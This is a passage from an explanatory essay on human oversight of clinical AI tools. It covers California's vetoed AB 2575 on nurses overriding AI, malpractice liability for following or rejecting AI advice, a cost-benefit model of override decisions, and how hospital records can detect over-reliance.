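The California Nurses Association and the state labor federation sponsored the bill. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, said that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the patient, and that corporations want machines to overrule them. In another National Nurses United release, Reding said that employers introduce new AI mostly without nurses' knowledge and want to use it to cut labor costs. The association's members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI the same week the legislature passed AB 2575, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

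The unions also want to protect jobs, and the labor federation's president said the bill would keep AI tools from replacing its members' jobs, but that doesn't make the argument about patients wrong. A nurse at the bedside may see that a patient is confused or grey in the face before anyone enters it in the record, and the hospital loses that information if she is afraid to act on it.

The hospitals answered that nurses and doctors can also be wrong. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), an August 18 letter to senators on behalf of a coalition that included physicians' groups, claimed that the bill would let a worker override potentially life-saving AI output without review or supervision. It also claimed that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine each other's decisions.

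The claim about unsupervised overrides doesn't fit the final text, which preserved the standard of care and the authority of licensing boards, and allowed employers to show that they had disciplined a worker for another reason. The concern about peer review is harder to dismiss. Suppose a nurse rejected a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient. The hospital should be able to act on that, but it would have had to show that it was responding to the missing examination and not to the override.

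The hospitals also objected to the cost and paperwork of the notice. The University of California estimated that the April 23 version would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing its tools and getting data from vendors. According to the California Assembly, the state expected the Labor Commissioner's work on retaliation to cost more than $300,000 a year. Legislators dropped the notice, which was probably the most expensive part of the bill but also the only part that told staff they could override a tool.

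### The governor's veto

The Assembly approved the final text 51 to 16 on August 31. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards outside the office's expertise. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he also considered the "solely" test impractical, but supported the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to them.

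Newsom's objection had a point, even though the final text said that the Commissioner didn't have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. Suppose a nurse declines an alert, the patient develops sepsis, and the hospital fires her for a poor assessment. To find out whether that was the real reason, the Commissioner would have to ask whether a competent nurse might have declined the alert too. A bill could deal with this by letting the Commissioner consult a panel of nurses or a licensing board.

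The "solely" test would also have been a problem for the nurse, because a hospital with any other genuine reason for firing her could say that it had not acted solely because of the override. The bill would have most clearly protected staff who were punished for missing an acceptance target when no patient had come to harm. It would have protected them less well when a patient died after an override, which is probably the situation they fear most.

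Newsom's message doesn't discuss the liability clause, according to Nonalgorithmic, so it is unclear whether he opposed it. The clause didn't depend on the Labor Commissioner, and legislators could reintroduce it separately.

Clinicians in California still have some protection under SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027. According to Holland & Knight, employers can't discipline or fire someone based on software output alone and must corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for too many overrides, a manager would probably have to look at the cases before punishing her. But the law doesn't give her a right to override the tool, and a manager who wanted to punish her could look for corroboration in the same patients' charts.

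### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A doctor can be sued for following an AI tool's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. In either case, the usual legal test is whether she acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Following the tool's recommendation isn't a complete defense, but the recommendation may influence what a jury considers reasonable.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with 2,000 US adults acting as mock jurors. Each read one of four scenarios in which a doctor's treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favorably if she had accepted advice to provide standard care, but rejecting advice to provide nonstandard care gave her no similar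 protection.

Part of this result may have little to do with AI. A doctor who rejects advice to give standard care ends up giving unusual care, and participants may have blamed her for that. The scenarios in which the AI recommended unusual care are more informative. Doctors normally expect standard care to protect them in court, but in this experiment it didn't clearly help a doctor who had rejected the AI's recommendation. A doctor who learned of these results would have some reason to follow the tool when it recommends standard care, and little legal reason to resist it when it recommends something else.

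These were individual reactions to short scenarios. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many malpractice claims settle before a trial. The experiment also doesn't apply well to the man with prostate cancer, because surveillance, radiotherapy and surgery are all standard care for him. If he chose surgery despite a Low result, his urologist could defend the decision with a note recording his wishes and the risks they had discussed.

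In radiology, the AI's output can become evidence in a malpractice suit. If a radiologist dismisses a spot the software marked and it turns out to be cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark. A radiologist who worries about this may order a biopsy for every marked spot, including those she is fairly sure are harmless. If she and the software both miss a cancer, she might argue that it was hard to see, and having that defense could make an unmarked scan feel legally safer than it should.

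### When blame changes the decision

A small calculation shows how blame can change what a doctor does. Let p be the chance, in the doctor's own view, that the tool is wrong in this case. F is the cost to her of following wrong advice, R is the cost to her of rejecting right advice, and E is the effort of documenting an override. Overriding is in her own interest only if

pF > (1 − p)R + E

which is the same as

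p > (R + E) / (F + R)

If a doctor would be blamed equally for following wrong advice (F) and rejecting right advice (R), and documenting an override takes no effort, she should override when the probability that the tool is wrong (p) is above 50%. That is also best for the patient if both mistakes would do equal harm. Now suppose rejecting right advice brings her twice as much blame as following wrong advice, so F is 1 and R is 2, and documentation adds 0.3 to the burden of overriding. The threshold rises to 2.3 / 3, or about 77%, so a doctor who considered the tool 70% likely to be wrong would protect herself by following it.

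Incentives can also favor rejecting the tool's advice. If following wrong advice is twice as bad for a clinician as rejecting right advice, and documenting an override takes no effort, the threshold for overriding falls to a 33% chance that the advice is wrong. She would override advice that she considered 60% likely to be right. A hospital that disciplines people only for following bad recommendations could therefore lead clinicians to rely on the tool too little.

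Most doctors don't calculate like this, and many would accept some personal risk for a patient. Clinicians can also over-rely on AI without fearing the consequences of overriding it. The physicians in Pakistan and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could reject the AI's advice without risking their jobs or a lawsuit, but wrong advice still lowered their performance. A law like AB 2575 would not remove that effect.

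The pressure on clinicians doesn't always favor the tool. Doctors often dismiss drug-interaction alerts, for example, partly because it takes only one click. Clinicians probably drift toward whichever choice is quicker and easier to defend, which for some tools is accepting the advice and for others is dismissing it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning wards to require a written reason for every override, for a sample of all decisions (whether or not they follow the tool), or for no decisions, then comparing how often each group followed wrong advice.

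### What a hospital's records can reveal

A hospital can check whether clinicians are relying solely on an AI tool without waiting for a complaint. To do this, it needs a record of what the tool recommended, when the output appeared, what the clinician ordered and how the patient fared. From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require health care providers to monitor the effects of their clinical decision support systems for bias, according to Holland & Knight. Hospitals there may therefore need some of these records anyway.

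The override rate is the easiest measure, but it is hard to interpret alone. A rate near zero could mean that nobody checks the tool or that the tool is almost always right. Still, staff can't have caught more errors than the number of times they overrode the tool. If a sample of charts shows that the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 2%, they must have followed wrong advice in at least 8%.

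The time between the tool's output and the clinician's order can show whether she had a chance to think about the result. As with the nurse's five-second clicks, a short time alone proves little, and a long time may only mean that she was interrupted. Comparing her easy and hard cases is more useful. If she takes eight seconds to accept a result whether it fits the rest of the chart or contradicts the latest scan, she probably isn't looking at the scan.

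The most direct measure is how often clinicians accept advice that later proves wrong. An error can look obvious to reviewers who know that the patient died, so they should judge the case from what was available at the time, without seeing the outcome or the tool's advice. If they would have made the same mistake, the clinician may have exercised good judgement. Sole reliance on the tool is more likely if they easily spot the error and the clinician accepted the advice in seconds.

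### Two wards with the same override rate

Two hypothetical wards each receive 1,000 recommendations from a tool that is right 90% of the time, and staff on each ward override 50 of them (5%). For simplicity, overriding wrong advice in this example always leads to the right decision, and overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | 45 | 5 |
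| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55 | 95 |
| Final decisions that are right | 94% | 86% |

Ward A improves on the tool's 90% accuracy, while ward B does worse than if its staff had accepted every recommendation. Ward B's overrides are no better than random. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were chosen at random, about 5 would be wrong and 45 right, the same as in ward B. An administrator who saw only the 5% override rate would consider the wards equally careful.

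Reliance isn't fully appropriate on ward A either, because its staff accept more than half of the tool's wrong advice. Even if all 50 of their overrides had been correct, 50 errors would have gone uncorrected.

To tell the wards apart, the hospital should start by reviewing the overrides. There are only 50 on each ward, and reviewers would find that 45 were justified on ward A and 5 on ward B. Accepted recommendations are harder to compare because about 6% are wrong on ward A and 10% on ward B, and a random sample of 100 from each could easily miss the difference. With about 400 from each, the hospital would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

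The hospital should not respond by setting a higher override target. If ward B doubled its overrides to 100 and chose them no better than before, it would correct 10 errors and introduce 90, and its accuracy would fall to 82%. The ward's staff may need training to spot information the tool lacks, or more time with each patient. They may also be overriding for a good reason that the reviewers haven't understood, so someone should ask them.

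The same records could help a manager find and punish the clinicians who override most. If staff suspect this, they may accept more of the tool's advice, or open each chart for a minute without reading it so that the log looks better. A hospital could reduce the risk by reporting results by ward and keeping individual figures from anyone who decides on pay or discipline. Reviewers would still need some way to act if they found a clinician endangering patients.

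The prostate clinic needs a different measure, because ArteraAI Prostate doesn't recommend a treatment and three treatments may be right for a man with a Low result. The clinic could record each man's fears before his result arrives, then compare the men's choices. If 95% of those who feared incontinence chose surveillance, and so did 95% of those who feared leaving a tumor in place, their priorities would seem to have made no difference. The clinic could then compare these choices with the ones men made before it bought the software. If the two groups used to choose differently, their decisions may now rest on the Low result alone, even if each man's record contains a signed order and a note that his urologist discussed all three treatments.
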